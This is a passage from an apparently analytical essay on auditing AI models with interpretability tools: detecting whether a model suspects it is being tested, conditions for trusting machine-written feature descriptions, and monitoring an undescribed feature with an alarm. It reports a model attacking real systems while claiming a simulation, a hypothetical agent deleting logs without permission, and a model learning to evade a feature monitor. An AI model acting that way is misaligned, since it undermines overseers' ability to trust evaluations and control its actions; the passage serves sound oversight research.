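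Researchers checked the measure by changing how likely the model should be to suspect a test. The measure was mostly higher on tests than in real use. When they strengthened a direction for being tested, the measure rose on all six tests they examined, and it fell when they weakened the direction. On eleven sets of prompts rewritten to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within noise.

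Šekrst and Geld object that a state which only detects artificial-looking prompts would produce the same results. This objection holds for the comparison with real use and for the rewritten prompts. It is less convincing for the steering experiment, where the direction came from a prompt that simply stated that the model was being tested. A detector of exam-like formatting would be unlikely to respond to that statement, but a state that represents testing as a topic would, and so would a belief that the model is being tested.

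The measure flagged two of 50 real transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. This is a small clue, since testing was the topic but the model had no particular reason to think it was being tested. An auditor could distinguish the three explanations by using conversations for which their predictions differ.

| Conversation | Belief that this is a test | Exam-like wording | Testing as a topic |
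|---|---|---|---|
| A student pastes in an exam question and explains that it is homework | Low | High | Low |
| An ordinary request comes with a file showing that the session is staged | High | Low | High |
| A colleague asks for help in designing a safety test | Low | Low | High |

Even a clear result might not show what guides the model's actions. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that awareness of being tested may be several partly independent things, such as detecting a test, saying so and acting on it. They discuss an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic afterwards warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

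For some decisions, the auditor doesn't need to know whether the state is a belief. If inhibiting it makes the model behave worse, her test results are probably too favorable, whatever the state represents. But to fix the tests, she does need to know what it represents. If the state tracks artificial prompts, more natural wording would be enough. If the model detects that it is being tested by using many different clues, removing a few of them may not help.

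Later audits have raised the same problem. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considers that it may be in a test in about 29% of behavioral-audit transcripts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the assessment of that model underestimates its awareness of tests. It adds that the evaluators are mostly models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. All of them could therefore miss the same unfamiliar feature.

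### Rules for reporting what a state does

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions that a machine-written description should meet before an auditor relies on it.

Their *independence* condition requires a check that could prove a description wrong and that the describing model could not have learned to pass during training. Auditors would take a sample of claims about what states do, alter those states, and compare the audited model's behavior with what the claims predict. They would score each description by the share of its predictions that were correct. This condition is the most valuable of the three because it tests the part of a description that reconstruction does not. But a sample measures only how reliable the descriptions are in general. If 45 of 50 claims pass, auditors still don't know whether an untested claim about hidden aims is true, so they should directly test any claim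 that an important conclusion depends on.

Under the *reference* condition, reports should put identifying text and characterizing text in separate fields. "Active on 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" would go in the first field and "softens bad news" in the second, where it would count as a hypothesis until it passed an intervention test. This takes little effort and would stop readers from treating a good reconstruction score as support for both statements. But some phrases are hard to sort. "Planning a rhyme with 'rabbit'" both helps to locate the state and describes what it is for. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing such a phrase. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the phrase. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the couplet experiment.

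The *stakes* condition requires stronger evidence when acting on a wrong description would do more harm. Auditors would also publish how often the describing model's checkable claims are false, and assume that its uncheckable claims are false at least that often. The published rate would help them interpret an intervention test. Suppose true claims pass the test 90% of the time and false ones pass 20% of the time. If 60% of the claims tested are true, a claim that passes has about an 87% chance of being true. If only 30% are true, the chance is about 66%.

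It is less clear that the error rate for checkable claims is a minimum for the others. Claims about what a model is doing internally are harder to check than claims about the text it has read, but that doesn't mean they are false more often. Šekrst and Geld themselves say nothing guarantees that the two rates are equal. It would be safer to report the first rate for checkable claims only, and to measure the other with interventions.

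The characterizing field would be empty for an undescribed feature. The auditor can still record the feature's index and dictionary, the texts that activate it, its measured effects and the situations in which she tested them. An empty field is better than a fluent guess because the next auditor can see that the feature still needs to be described.

### Monitoring a feature by its index

An auditor can also monitor an undescribed feature while people use the model. The program that runs the model calculates the strength of feature 3310 at every token and raises an alarm when it exceeds a set level. This takes little compute for a feature from a sparse autoencoder, but an NLA has to write a whole text for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

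Suppose the auditor has records of 5,000 sessions in which the model worked as a programming agent. It deleted log files without permission in 80 of them. Feature 3310 exceeded the alarm level in 40 sessions, including 30 of those 80. The model therefore deleted logs without permission in 75% of the sessions with an alarm and about 1% of the others. If these rates hold on new sessions of the same kind, the alarm is useful even though nobody can say what the feature responds to. She could have a person review each session that triggers the alarm, or require permission before the agent deletes anything.

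She can conclude much less when the alarm doesn't go off. It missed 50 of the 80 bad sessions, so the model can evidently delete logs without strongly activating this feature. Other kinds of harm might not involve the feature at all.

Now suppose a hospital starts using the model for scheduling, and the alarm goes off in 200 of the first 5,000 sessions. The model might be about to do something harmful five times as often as before, or the feature might respond to something that is common and harmless in hospitals. If the auditor knew that the feature tracked an approaching deadline, for example, she could have expected more alarms around shift changes and considered what the model might do under time pressure. With only an index, she has to read a sample of the 200 sessions and measure the alarm's accuracy again. She can at least see from the higher rate that her old figures may no longer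 apply, but she would have no such sign if the feature's effect changed while the rate stayed the same.

Turning the feature off permanently carries a similar risk. In the programming sessions, this might prevent some deletions and do no visible damage. But the feature could also help the model refuse a dangerous request in a situation she never tested, and without a description of the feature, she has little reason to test that situation.

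The index also stops being reliable when the developer updates the model. The auditor can search the new version for the closest matching feature, but it may have different effects, so she would have to repeat the intervention tests and set a new alarm level. If the developer trains the new version to avoid alarms, the model may learn to delete logs without activating the feature, and there would be fewer alarms even though the model deleted logs as often as before.
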